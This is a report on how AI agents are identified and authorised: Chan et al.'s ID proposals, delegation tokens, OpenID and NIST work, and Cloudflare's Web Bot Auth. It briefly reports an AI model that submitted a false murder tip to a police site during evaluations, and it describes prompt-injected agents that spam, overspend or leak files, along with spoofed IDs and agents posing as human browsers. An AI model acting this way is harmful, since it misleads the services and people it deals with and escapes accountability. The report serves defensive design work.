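# Agent authentication in practice: how standards bodies, Cloudflare and the payment networks identify AI agents, measured against the proposals of Chan et al.

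## What Chan and colleagues proposed

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks for a user with little supervision, such as browsing websites, filling in forms, sending email, writing code and buying things. Agent authentication refers to the methods that website operators, banks and other agents can use to check what they are dealing with and on whose behalf it acts. Between January 2024 and January 2025, Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, published three papers with different groups of co-authors on what these methods should achieve so that someone can be held accountable for what agents do. Standards bodies and companies have since produced their own schemes, including delegation tokens, signed web requests and agent payment protocols.

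The papers start from the problem that a website's operator often cannot tell which agent acted on the site, what is known about that agent, or whom to contact. A person harmed by the agent usually knows even less. On July 18, 2026, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model that Anthropic had set to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of sensitive forms on real websites among four kinds of unintended action, and reports that the company notified each government agency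 involved.

Of the 30 prominent agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), 21 have no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Only seven have published identifying strings and network addresses that a website can check. Six send a string like an ordinary Chrome browser's, from a home or local connection, so that their traffic looks human.

### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

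Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, defined visibility as information about who uses AI agents, and where, why and how. They assessed three ways to increase it. An agent identifier accompanies an agent's output and shows that an agent, or one particular agent, produced it. In real-time monitoring, the deployer (the organisation that runs an agent for its users) watches for problems as they happen and can intervene. Activity logs are records that investigators can read afterwards.

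How much an identifier achieves depends on which outputs carry it, who can see it and how specific it is. A request to a web service could carry it in a header, but an image needs a watermark, which a determined user may be able to remove. An identifier that shows only that some agent took part would satisfy a rule that bots must disclose themselves, but an investigator needs one that singles out the agent. Chan and colleagues would attach an "agent card" to the identifier, with information about the underlying system, the particular copy, and the people and companies behind it. A regulator who hears of an agent running a financial scam could then match the identifier on the transactions to a card, and ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down.

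They also noted that an agent can start other agents, called sub-agents, to do parts of its task, and that stopping the first agent may leave the rest running. In early 2024 there was no method for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent. The difficulty with sub-agents recurs in the later papers.

### What an ID contains

Chan, Kolt and colleagues worked out the identifier in detail in *IDs for AI Systems* (June 2024). Their unit is the instance, meaning one user and one history of interaction, or roughly a single chat session. Two people who use the same product have two instances. Regenerating a reply creates another, because the two conversations can then diverge. They chose such a narrow unit because copies of the same system behave differently once one of them has received harmful instructions or been hijacked by an attacker. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a work of legal scholarship,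 likewise argues that any path to accountability requires establishing which AI entity did what, whoever ends up liable.

Chan and colleagues define an ID as a container for an identifier and attributes. The identifier is a unique string that refers to an instance of an AI system, and an attribute is any information that could pertain to that instance. Aircraft already work this way, since a tail number leads to the maintenance and incident history of one plane. Chan and colleagues assume the identifier has the simple form `system_identifier:instance_identifier`. All instances of a system share the same system identifier, which changes if the underlying model changes. Each instance also has its own instance identifier.

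Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest three attributes for a deployer to include or link to: a system card (the developer's description of the system and its test results), a database of incidents associated with the system, and the IDs of ancestor and descendant instances (an agent is the ancestor of any sub-agent it starts). Oddly, the list omits the deployer's name, although they give it elsewhere as an example of an attribute and anyone who wants to complain would need it first.

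None of this helps if anyone can fake an ID, so a verifiable ID has to withstand three kinds of attack:

- Tampering, where an attacker alters the ID on its way to the recipient.
- ID spoofing, where an attacker makes up an ID and passes it off as the work of, say, a reputable deployer.
- Instance spoofing, where an attacker takes a genuine ID and uses it for a different instance.

Much of the defence relies on digital signatures, which use a pair of keys, one secret and one public. The signer uses the secret key to compute a code from a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the code matches the message. If even one character of the message changes, the check fails. A valid signature shows who signed the message and that it has not changed since, but the message may still be false.

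Ordinary web encryption already deals with tampering in transit, and a signature by the ID's author deals with ID spoofing. Instance spoofing is harder to prevent, because a signed ID that an attacker copies whole will still pass the check. Something must tie the ID to the particular output it came with, and Chan and colleagues point to C2PA, a standard for attaching provenance records to media, as one model. The information in the ID may still be wrong. They observe that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 but, as of April 2024, had not updated the model's system card.

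*AI Identity* (2026) later objected that the uniqueness of an instance can't be enforced without tying it to hardware, because anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them and run many instances at once. The objection is strongest for agents that people run themselves. A deployer that starts every session on its own machines can at least number the sessions, though this helps only if one trusts the deployer.

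### One faulty agent, several services

The second paper's clearest case for IDs, which Chan and colleagues credit to the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, involves an agent that goes wrong without its user noticing. A user asks an agent to find media and shopping recommendations across many services, and the agent gives its ID to each. Then it malfunctions, perhaps because it followed instructions planted in a web page, an attack known as prompt injection. It spams a discussion forum, sends malformed requests to a search engine and tries to inject instructions into other agents.

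Each service flags the behaviour, blocks that ID and uses the information in it to notify the deployer. Once the deployer has complaints from several unrelated services about the same ID, it can look up the instance, see what happened, shut it down and tell the user, while other users' agents keep running.

Without the ID, each service can still defend itself by revoking the agent's API key, the string a program presents to get into a service, or by blocking its network address. But the agent can move on to the next service, and nothing connects the forum's complaint with the search engine's. If the identifier covered only the system, the complaints would reach the right company, but it would then have to search through its sessions for the one at fault.

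Chan and colleagues admit that it is unclear how much harm such an agent would do, and a deployer might ignore the complaints. They make even more modest claims about a second scenario, in which a user's agent creates sub-agents at several deployers and has them make scam phone calls. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID with the call. Police get a warrant for the deployers' logs if they need one, then follow the links from those IDs back to the original agent and its user. But police could also ask internet providers to trace network addresses, so the IDs might only save time. A user can also easily evade the links by pasting the history of one instance into a new one by hand, or by choosing deployers that issue no IDs.

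### Binding, certification and the trouble with OAuth

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) made IDs part of a larger programme of agent infrastructure, meaning technical systems and shared protocols outside the agent that shape how it interacts with the world. Traffic lights and speed cameras do the same for drivers, whatever their training. In this paper, an instance includes the tools and memory available to the agent as well as its user and history. To attribute actions to agents and people, the paper separates three things that people often conflate when they discuss "agent identity".

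Identity binding links an agent or its actions to a person or company with legal standing. Someone first authenticates the identity, then links it to the agent. Agents are not legal entities, so existing law is hard to apply to them without such a link. The identity need not be public. A trusted intermediary could keep the name and release it only when, for instance, a court case requires it. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) pursues this option, in opposition to an industry that treats "no anonymous agents" as a baseline requirement, and presents a national identity layer in China as a working example.

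Certification covers the tools for making, checking and revoking claims about an agent instance, such as which tools it can use, how much it may do without human approval, or whether it deletes sensitive data after use. Nobody yet knows how to verify some of these claims, and certifiers can be careless. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without.

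Finally, an agent ID is at minimum a unique identifier for an instance, and it can also present the instance's certificates and bound identities. An agent can have one of the three without the others. For example, a bank may have verified a customer's passport without knowing which of the customer's agents made a payment, and an ID may identify an instance exactly without linking it to anyone.

AI agents might use the login systems the web already has. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the usual one, a standard that gives a third-party application limited access to a user's account at another service. The user approves the access, and the application receives a token, a string that it presents with its requests instead of the user's password.

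Chan and colleagues accept that OAuth tokens can help trace an incident, but object that each token is specific to one service. If an agent books a hotel with one token and a flight with another, the two companies cannot tell from the tokens that they dealt with the same agent. The tokens also cannot link a sub-agent's activity to the agent that created it, and they do not cover interactions between two agents. These objections apply to OAuth as it stood. Chan's later blog post, *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, suggests that ways of authorising agents could extend existing protocols for delegated access.

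Besides attribution, the 2025 paper calls for ways to report incidents and for rollbacks, which void or undo what an agent has done, as banks already do with fraudulent payments. But rollbacks cannot reverse a physical injury, and users who count on them may supervise their agents less.

### How far the authors would go

The recommendations are more cautious than the scenarios suggest. *Visibility into AI Agents* ends by calling for further study and explicitly does not advocate immediate implementation. *IDs for AI Systems* recommends limited experimentation, especially where agents move money or contact people. It suggests that a service might slow down agents that present no ID but should still let them in.

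That last condition is hard to reconcile with the scam call example, where the suggested answer to evasion is for the telephone company to require an ID before it connects anyone. Allowing calls without an ID protects people who have good reasons not to use one, but it also lets scammers through. Chan and colleagues do not resolve this conflict.

Privacy is one of those good reasons. An identifier alone reveals nothing about its user, but timestamps and incident reports might. The deployer's internal list matching IDs to accounts would too, if it leaked or a government demanded it. Businesses could also track a long-running agent from site to site by its ID, as they now track people with cookies. If IDs are easy to steal, an innocent user may have to explain spam that someone else sent.

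People who run agents on their own or rented hardware have no deployer to issue an ID. If services required one, these users would have to go through a deployer or lose access. Chan and colleagues suggest a free, automated issuer modeled on Let's Encrypt, the non-profit that made website certificates easy to get, but leave the details to future work.

All three papers are proposals, and none is based on a trial of an ID system. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) lists identifiers for specific instances among the approaches under development, but says it is too early to tell whether they will prove effective or practical at scale. The idea has still gained support. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats IDs that distinguish otherwise identical agents and sub-agents as a foundational control. Chan expects companies to provide most agent infrastructure because it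 makes their products more useful, but to have weaker incentives where the benefit is protection against systemic risks.

### Five questions for any scheme

The five questions below are this report's arrangement of the papers' aims, for comparing schemes with quite different purposes. The papers themselves contain no checklist.

1. Does it identify the instance? Naming the product or the company is a start, but it leaves someone to search for the copy at fault.
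2. Does it lead to someone answerable? The name can stay confidential, so long as a person with a legitimate claim has a way to reach whoever is responsible.
3. Does it carry safety information? A system card, a record of past incidents or a certificate would count, as would a link to one.
4. Does it link sub-agents to their origin? The hard case is a sub-agent that runs at a different deployer from the agent that started it.
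5. Does it help others stop or repair harm? Blocking one agent across several services would count, and so would reaching a deployer who can shut it down or reversing a payment it should never have made.

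## Delegation tokens from South et al. and the OpenID Foundation

In January 2025, the same month that Chan and colleagues published their objections to OAuth, South, Marro and six colleagues, including Chan, proposed extending it. Their paper, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, describes how a user could authorise an agent in a form that other parties can check. A website should be able to verify that its visitor is an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the person has permitted what it is about to do. The paper refers readers to *IDs for AI Systems* for the contents of an agent's ID and adopts its three attacks as threats to defend against. It adds a way to verify whom the agent acts for and what that person has permitted.

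Delegation tokens build on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that tells a website who its user is. An OpenID Provider, such as Google, checks the user's password and issues an ID token, a signed statement about the user that the website can verify. People who sign in to a shop with their Google account already use ID tokens.

### The three tokens

South and colleagues keep the ordinary login token and add two more:

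- The user ID token holds information about the person. The OpenID Provider issues and signs it.
- The agent-ID token holds information about the agent. This can be just a unique identifier, or it can include documentation, known limitations and links to other AI systems. The user registers the agent with the provider, which issues the token, while the agent's owner keeps the agent's secret keys.
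- The delegation token records that the user authorises the agent to do certain things. The user issues and signs it.

The delegation token refers to the other two tokens, for example by a hash, a short code computed from a token's contents that changes if they do. An attacker therefore cannot swap in another agent's ID without breaking the link. The delegation token also contains an expiry time, or an address where services can check whether the user has revoked it. It can include the agent's goal, its limits and an address for logs.

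A service that receives the tokens checks the user's signature, confirms that the two ID tokens are valid, and compares the agent's request with the limits. It has to trust the OpenID Provider, but it doesn't need to have dealt with the agent before.

It is less clear who signs the delegation token. Few people have their own signing key, and in an appendix South and colleagues have the provider issue the token instead of the user. In that case, a service has only the provider's assurance that the user agreed.

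### Booking a flight

This invented booking builds on the holiday example in the paper. Ana logs in with her OpenID Provider and receives a user ID token. When she opens a session with an AI travel assistant, its deployer registers the new agent with the provider in the background, which produces an agent-ID token. She asks for a return flight to Lisbon on the first weekend in May for no more than €300, and says the agent may look at her calendar but not change it.

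A language model turns this into a list of permissions: read the calendar, buy a ticket on one named booking site, spend up to €300, stop after 24 hours. Ana reads the list and notices that the model has applied the €300 to each leg of the trip. She corrects the limit and signs the list, which creates the delegation token.

Calendar access is easy, since people already grant it to applications through OAuth. For the ticket, Ana could paste her card number into the chat and tell the agent to keep to the budget, but then only the agent's reliability would protect her money. South and colleagues would leave the card details with the booking site and have the site enforce the limit. The agent presents its tokens, and the site checks them, sells the agent a €280 ticket and logs the purchase under the agent's identifier. If a hidden instruction on a web page had led the agent to try to buy a €900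 seat, the site would have refused the sale, because Ana had signed a limit of €300.

This protection would not stop the agent from booking the wrong weekend for €280. If Ana had approved two booking sites, the agent could also buy a ticket at each, because South and colleagues describe no running total that the sites share. Google's payment protocol AP2 later used another form of signed delegation, the mandate, to record what a user has agreed to buy.

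### Why the limits are not in plain language

South and colleagues give two main reasons for translating Ana's English instructions into structured rules. A phrase such as "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts, and an attacker can use prompt injection to make a language model ignore its instructions. Ordinary software can enforce a structured rule, such as read-only access to a folder, the same way every time.

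South et al. recommend applying access rules to resources, meaning the files, accounts, websites and tools an agent may use, and treating descriptions of the task as guidance. Resources can be listed, whereas "draft a financial report" could involve almost anything. In their example, a user lets an agent read and write in the folders for a project called projectAlpha but not in the financial ones. A model finds the relevant folders, writes a rule that explicitly denies access to one named "financials2023", and shows the result to the user. Even if the agent is then hijacked and tries to leak the financial records, it cannot open them.

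The user reviews the translation because the translator is a language model and can make mistakes. Users may miss subtle ones, especially in a long list. An attacker could also target the translation to obtain permissions the user never intended, and a correct list may become outdated as the user's folders change. Even a correct rule works only if the service enforces it. South and colleagues acknowledge these problems but leave testing the translation to future work, so the paper doesn't show how often it fails.

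### Sign-ins, tracking and an alternative

With OpenID Connect, a user may have to approve the agent separately at every service, much as someone setting up a new email program has to log in to each account again. The agent could avoid this by presenting its delegation token directly, but the service would lose some assurance that the token is fresh and valid.

Privacy is the more serious problem. The provider takes part in every login, so it can see which services a person's agents visit and build a profile of that person. South and colleagues suggest giving an agent a different pseudonym at each service, but this mainly prevents the services from linking the agent's visits, because the provider still knows which pseudonyms belong together.

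Pseudonyms also cause a problem in Chan and colleagues' faulty agent scenario, where a forum and a search engine both report the same ID. With pseudonyms, the two would report different IDs, and only the provider could tell that both belong to the same agent.

South and colleagues also consider Verifiable Credentials, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard. An issuer signs a set of claims, and the holder keeps the credential and presents it directly, so no central provider has to handle each login. The holder can also reveal only some of the claims. But OpenID Connect already has well-tested software for renewing tokens, revoking them and restricting them to one service, and developers using Verifiable Credentials would have to rebuild much of it. South and colleagues think a mixture will often be most practical, such as an agent-ID token with a credential inside it.

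### The OpenID Foundation's white paper

Tobin South, the plan's first author, later led a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, the non-profit that maintains OpenID Connect. The Foundation's board commissioned it in April 2025, according to the Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence Identity Management Community Group* page, and it came out that October. The white paper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), cites both the three-token plan and Chan et al.'s *IDs for AI Systems*, the latter for the point that identifying an agent involves knowing which instance acted. However, it favours a simpler arrangement, a single access token that names both the user and the agent. When a token doesn't name the agent, a service's logs often show the agent's actions as the user's own.

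South considers existing OAuth adequate for an agent that works inside one organisation while its user is present. An employee's assistant might query the customer database, update the project tracker and search the internal knowledge base. All three use the same company login system, and administrators can set or withdraw the agent's permissions in one place. The OpenID Foundation's announcement, *New whitepaper tackles AI agent identity challenges* (2025), adds that this works only because agents remain relatively simple and people check on them often.

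Outside those conditions, South finds several unsolved problems. When an agent hands work to a sub-agent, it should pass on only part of its authority, and the service at the end of the chain should be able to trace that authority back to the user. Agents can ask a central server for a narrower token at each step, which is slow but makes permission easy to withdraw. They can also use tokens such as Macaroons, which any holder can narrow without contacting the issuer, but a user who changes their mind has no clear way to immediately cancel the tokens further down the chain. South suggests limiting each credential to a fixed number of operations, which would limit the damage if cancellation is delayed.

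Work across organisations is difficult even for a single agent. A financial adviser's agent may need data from a bank, an investment platform and a credit agency, and no login system covers all three. Long tasks are also difficult, because setting up a new employee's accounts and benefits can take weeks, far longer than a normal login session. For these, South points to CIBA, an existing standard that lets an agent send a request to someone's phone and continue with other work while it waits.

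Asking for approval more often is not always safer, though. An agent that shifts an advertising budget may make hundreds of changes in seconds. If it asks about each one, people start to approve without reading, a problem known as consent fatigue. South proposes setting limits in advance, as in the three-token plan. But limits wide enough for an unpredictable agent will usually allow more than it needs, and South concedes that this conflicts with the rule of giving software as little access as possible.

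### What the Foundation did next

The Foundation's community group on AI collects use cases and looks for gaps in standards, but leaves writing protocols to working groups. In March 2026 its threat modelling subgroup answered a request for information about agent security from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) suggests that many companies have not reached even the stage that the white paper calls workable. Members described private equity firms whose AI assistants log in to email with a partner's credentials, and insurers whose agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. These accounts name no firms, but they explain the subgroup's main recommendation, that every agent have its own credentials, linked to both the software and the person or organisation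 behind it.

The subgroup also separates the identity of an agent's code from that of a running instance, and both from the agent's context, such as its system prompt. Two agents with the same model but different prompts may act quite differently, and Chan and colleagues had chosen the instance as their unit for much the same reason. Identity systems have no standard way to record this difference, and there is no agreement on whether an agent keeps its identity after an update.

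The subgroup insists that an agent's identity must be traceable to a human or a corporation so that someone can be held liable, and it offers the card networks' rules as a model. That link can break when a person's request passes through several agents, because the last service may see only that "Agent D" sent the request.

### NIST's project

NIST has a separate project on agent identity. In a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose to demonstrate how companies can apply existing standards, including OAuth and OpenID Connect, to their own agents. Among many other questions, they ask how to tie an agent's actions back to a human's authorisation. The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to the description of a November talk by NIST's Ryan Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards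 for Agent Identity* (2026).

The project leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, at least at first, because companies have more control over agents in their own systems. This is a sensible starting point for a laboratory demonstration, but it excludes the case that matters most for the Chan papers, where a forum or a telephone company has to deal with a stranger's agent.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 27, 2026 post that draws on the responses, acknowledges that a business serving consumers has little or no control over their agents' identities and may not be able to tell an agent from a person, especially if the person has handed over a password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, is in the early stages of looking at credentials that link agents to their users. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also the easy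 one. On October 27, NIST published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second in the series.

### Tracing delegation after the fact

At the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, a proposal called AUDIT addresses chains of agents directly. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight and ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. The user's agent had contacted a booking agency's agent, which had contacted an airline's. The user wants a refund but cannot tell which of the three agents was at fault.

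Under the proposal, each party keeps records of its own part, and all the records share an identifier that travels with the requests. One record might state that an agent allowed a sub-agent to send email for the next half hour. No one may remove or reorder earlier links in the chain of delegation. An auditor can later assemble the records and compare what the user asked for with what each agent did. For important actions, the parties also register their records in a log that allows additions but no deletions. Kühlewind and Birkholz admit that none of this helps if a service refuses to keep records, or if all the operators collude.

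The shared identifier brings back the privacy problem and widens it. Services can use the identifier to link a user's activities, and a company that receives a request may learn who handled it earlier and roughly how large the whole job is. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that operators of existing tracing systems routinely use such data to profile accounts. They suggest using a separate identifier for each service or encrypting the shared one so that only chosen auditors can read it. Encryption seems to fit better with Chan and colleagues' idea of identity binding, in which the link to an identity stays hidden until someone has a legitimate reason to see it.

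In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked in May for a session to form a working group, and the IETF declined the request on July 6. The September version of the architecture was still an individual draft that the IETF had not adopted.

### The five questions

Delegation tokens are strongest on finding someone answerable and weakest on sub-agents at other companies.

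1. Does it identify the instance? It can, if the deployer registers each new session separately. South and colleagues allow for this but do not require it.
2. Does it lead to someone answerable? Yes, to the user, and the token also shows what the user permitted. That could matter in court, since the law sometimes holds people responsible for acts that their agent merely appeared to have authority for. But South and colleagues accept an email account as proof of identity, so the trail may end at a throwaway address.
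3. Does it carry safety information? The agent-ID token has room for documentation and known limitations, but a deployer can leave them out.
4. Does it link sub-agents to their origin? Only in part. South and colleagues suggest that a second agent restate the limits it has received, for the user or the first agent to approve and log. The white paper still counts chains across organisations as unsolved, and AUDIT is a proposal.
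5. Does it help others stop or repair harm? Spending limits and expiry times prevent some of it, and a user can revoke the token. A service can refuse the agent and record what happened, but the tokens provide no way to reverse a purchase. They also do nothing at a public web page that asks nobody to log in, or where an agent operates the browser as if it were the user. For those cases the white paper looks to Web Bot Auth.

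## Signed web requests and Web Bot Auth

Delegation tokens don't help on pages without a login. Site owners have traditionally tried to identify bots by the user agent, a line in each request where a program gives its own name, and by the network address the request comes from. In May 2025 Cloudflare, which delivers websites to visitors and filters out attacks and unwanted bots, called these methods broken and proposed that bots sign their requests.

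Any program can put another program's name in its User-Agent header, and agents often give Chrome's. IP addresses are harder to fake, but an agent on a cloud platform uses the platform's addresses. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, add that dedicated addresses are expensive and may have a bad reputation from earlier use. An agent could agree on a secret password with individual sites, but it would be impractical to do this with every site on the web.

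### How a site checks a signature

Cloudflare's method, Web Bot Auth, works in four steps:

1. The deployer creates a secret key and a matching public key. It publishes the public key in a directory, a small file at a fixed address on its own domain.
2. The agent adds three lines to each web request: the address of the directory, a description of what it is signing, and the signature.
3. The site, or a delivery network such as Cloudflare in front of it, fetches the public key and keeps a copy for later requests.
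4. The site or network checks that the signature matches the request and has not expired.

Suppose that Ana's travel assistant, from the flight example, looks up fares on a booking site. This invented request uses the fields in Meunier and Major's specification:

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Method and path | `GET /fares/lisbon` | The page the agent wants |
| Host | `booking.example` | The site it is asking |
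| `Signature-Agent` | `assistant.example`, as a full https address | Where to find the public key |
| Covered parts | `@authority` (the host), `@method`, `@path`, `signature-agent` | What the signature protects |
| `created` | December 1, 2026, 10:00:00 | When the agent signed |
| `expires` | December 1, 2026, 10:01:00 | When the signature stops working |
| `keyid` | A short code computed from the public key | Which key in the directory to use |
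| `tag` | `web-bot-auth` | What kind of signature this is |
| `Signature` | A long string of characters | The code made with the secret key |

A single line called `Signature-Input` contains the covered parts, times, key identifier and tag. A real request from ChatGPT's agent, which the programmer Simon Willison captured in August 2025, covered the same four parts and was valid for an hour. Meunier and Major recommend at most 24 hours, and Cloudflare advises in its setup instructions, *Web Bot Auth*, that a minute is often enough.

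If someone copies Ana's request and sends it to a bank, the check fails because the signature covers `booking.example` and not the bank's domain. The copy would still work at the booking site until 10:01, but only for the same page. If an agent signed only the host and the directory address, the minimum that the specification allows, a thief could request any page on the site or submit any form until the signature expired. Even a signature that covers the page does not cover the contents of a form unless the agent adds a hash of them. To prevent reuse, a site can ask the agent to include a number that it uses only once, and reject repeats.

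A stolen key is a bigger problem, because the specification has no way to cancel it immediately. The deployer can remove the key from the directory, but sites that have stored a copy will accept it until they next refresh.

### Signed agents at Cloudflare

Cloudflare already kept a list of "verified bots", such as search engine crawlers. In August 2025 it added a category for "signed agents". Lee's *The age of agents* describes these as agents that generally take directions from an end user instead of one company, sign their requests with Web Bot Auth, and comply with Cloudflare's policy. The first four were ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, and the remote browsers from Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

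To join the list, a deployer publishes its directory and submits a form. Cloudflare used to review every application by hand, but submissions have grown about sevenfold since 2023. In *BotBase for Operators*, Laxman describes the automated process that replaced manual review in August 2026. It validates the signature, looks for duplicates and passes doubtful cases to staff. Cloudflare now shows rejected applicants the reason.

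On July 1, 2026, Cloudflare merged signed agents into its list of verified bots. According to its *Verified bots* documentation, Cloudflare now labels each entry "direct" if only its operator can send requests through it, or "intermediary" if many different users can. Verified bots must identify themselves honestly and behave well, for example by keeping to reasonable request rates. If an organisation repeatedly breaks the rules, Cloudflare may remove all of that organisation's bots and agents from the list.

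The site owner decides what to let in. In *Your site, your rules*, Lee and Becker announced controls that let all customers, including those on the free plan, allow or block three groups separately: search crawlers, crawlers that collect training data, and agents acting for a person. Large customers can also write rules for individual bots. Verified bots are no longer let in automatically, because the owner must also allow their group. They also announced that from September 15, 2026, Cloudflare would block agents by default on pages with advertising, for all domains new to its network.

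### Who signs and who checks

OpenAI began signing its agent's requests on July 25, 2025, according to the bot-detection company DataDome. As of late November 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* lists Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel as companies that check OpenAI's signatures automatically. Sites on Vercel need no extra settings to let the browser in, while site owners using the other three have instructions for allowing it.

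Google is more cautious. Its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says that only some requests from its Google-Agent are signed, and advises sites to keep checking network addresses as well. Google announced the experiment on March 20, 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google-Agent joins the crawler list as AI browsing gets an official identity*. At Amazon, the team behind AgentCore Browser, a cloud browser for agents, wants each customer to sign with its own key. Cloudflare notes that sites would then see individual agents instead of a single service, though still not individual users.

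The method is not yet a standard. The IETF chartered a working group on October 23, 2025, with an April 2026 deadline for submitting the main specifications for approval. The group published Meunier and Major's text as its own draft only on September 1, 2026, and they had not yet submitted it for approval.

By March 2026 the draft's format had changed to include a label before the directory address, as Google's requests do. OpenAI's instructions still show the older form. Cloudflare proposed the method, but as of June its setup instructions warned that it would reject the newer form, so an agent that followed the latest draft could have failed Cloudflare's check.

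### What a signature reveals about the agent

A valid signature proves that the request came from someone who holds a key published at a particular address. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. This limits how well Web Bot Auth answers the five questions.

1. Does it identify the instance? No. The identifier is the address of the key directory, which all of a deployer's sessions can share. A sample of OpenAI's directory in Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures* lists one key, the same one that signed Willison's request, which suggests that sessions shared it. A deployer could add a session number in an extra signed line, but the draft does not require one.
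2. Does it lead to someone answerable? Often to a company, through its domain, but a deployer can abandon one domain and set up another. It does not lead to the user. The working group's charter, IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, excludes authenticating users. The March version of the draft, Meunier and Major's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (2026), prohibited keys tied to a particular person. The September version only warns that such keys expose personal information.
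3. Does it carry safety information? Not in the signature. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose a linked card with contact details, the agent's purpose and how often it expects to send requests. Nearly all of the card is optional, and it has no dedicated field for a system card or past incidents.
4. Does it link sub-agents to their origin? No, the draft leaves delegation out. A request can carry two signatures, for instance from an agent and from the remote browser it uses. The browser's signature can show that it forwarded the agent's signed request, but not that the agent authorised it to.
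5. Does it help others stop or repair harm? It helps a site block or slow down a deployer's agents, and often shows which company to contact. It cannot undo anything, and the protocol gives sites no way to warn each other.

In the faulty agent scenario, the forum and the search engine would both see valid signatures from the same deployer. Each could complain to the right company, which is an improvement on seeing only a Chrome user agent and an unrecognised network address. But the signatures would not show that the spam and the malformed requests came from the same instance.

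The sites could send the deployer copies of the signed requests. The deployer might then find the session by matching the times and pages against its logs, if it keeps them and is willing to look. Until the deployer found the session, the forum could tolerate the spam or block the deployer's address, which would also block other users' agents.

The scheme may not cover the agent's attempts to inject instructions into other agents, because the working group deals with websites meant for people and excludes interfaces between agents.

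Cloudflare is trying to provide more detail about who is behind a request. It has proposed using an existing HTTP header, `Forwarded`, in which a platform passes on information about the party it acts for. In Lee and Becker's example, the header names OpenAI. This would help when a request passes through several companies, but it would not identify an individual OpenAI user or session.

### Crawlers first, with Cloudflare at the gate

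Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, accepts that signatures are the right long-term tool but argues that Cloudflare built its version for crawlers and added agents as a label. Nemethi also objects that, under this design, Cloudflare decides which agents count as trustworthy and agents have to go through Cloudflare to be listed, which serves its business better than it serves an open web.

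The history partly supports the first complaint. The request to form the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* working group left most uses by agents out of scope because they were "more uncertain and complex". The approved charter includes agents that visit sites for users. Still, a signature that identifies only a company leaves out little about a crawler that works for that company, but an agent service may send each request for a different person, whom the signature doesn't identify.

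The protocol itself does not make Cloudflare a gatekeeper, because deployers host their own keys and any site can fetch them to check a signature. The ticket seller SeatGeek built its own checker for ChatGPT's agent and used Cloudflare's open-source code only to test the checker. Guerreiro and colleagues also propose a common format for lists of agents that anyone could publish. An early *DRAFT Charter* for the working group contained a warning against creating new "choke points", and the final version contains a request to avoid "architectural bottlenecks".

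Cloudflare has power over deployers because more than 20% of web domains use its network. Lee and Becker call the prospect of losing trusted status across them "a deterrent with teeth". If Cloudflare refuses to verify a deployer, an open protocol does little to help unless the owners of those sites make their own exceptions. Cloudflare's power could also help hold deployers accountable, since one that ignores a forum's complaints may listen to Cloudflare. But this depends on one company's judgement, and the protocol doesn't provide a way to appeal.

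### Knowing who is asking

Another criticism comes from companies that sell bot detection and so have an interest in making it. Prosopo (2026) points out that a verified agent can still copy a shop's catalogue too fast, take orders from a malicious user or have its credentials stolen, so the site still has to watch what the agent does.

Meunier and Major would agree, since their draft leaves such decisions to the site. A reliable name still lets a site record a deployer's past conduct and apply rules to that deployer without penalising it for an impostor's actions. TinyFish, a company newsletter, describes the result as a verifiable address for a counterparty, leaving the site to determine its purpose and limits. Delegation tokens could provide some of the missing permissions, and the card networks add payment information to signed requests.

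### People who run their own agents

Someone who runs an agent at home can also sign its requests. They need a domain and somewhere to host the directory, but they don't have to register with anyone to use the protocol. A personal domain may reveal who owns it, though, and the agent would show the same domain to every site. Meunier and Major advise anyone who doesn't want their agent to identify itself to use a different protocol. Renting a remote browser that signs requests would remove the need for a personal domain, but it would bring back the dependence on a deployer that Chan and colleagues wanted to avoid.

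The draft is compatible with Chan and colleagues' wish that services still let in agents without IDs. Meunier and Major write that a site can infer nothing about the sender from a missing signature and has no grounds to treat the request differently, though they leave the decision to the site. Cloudflare's defaults are stricter. Lee and Becker confirm that it still blocks unverified bots unless the site owner chooses otherwise.

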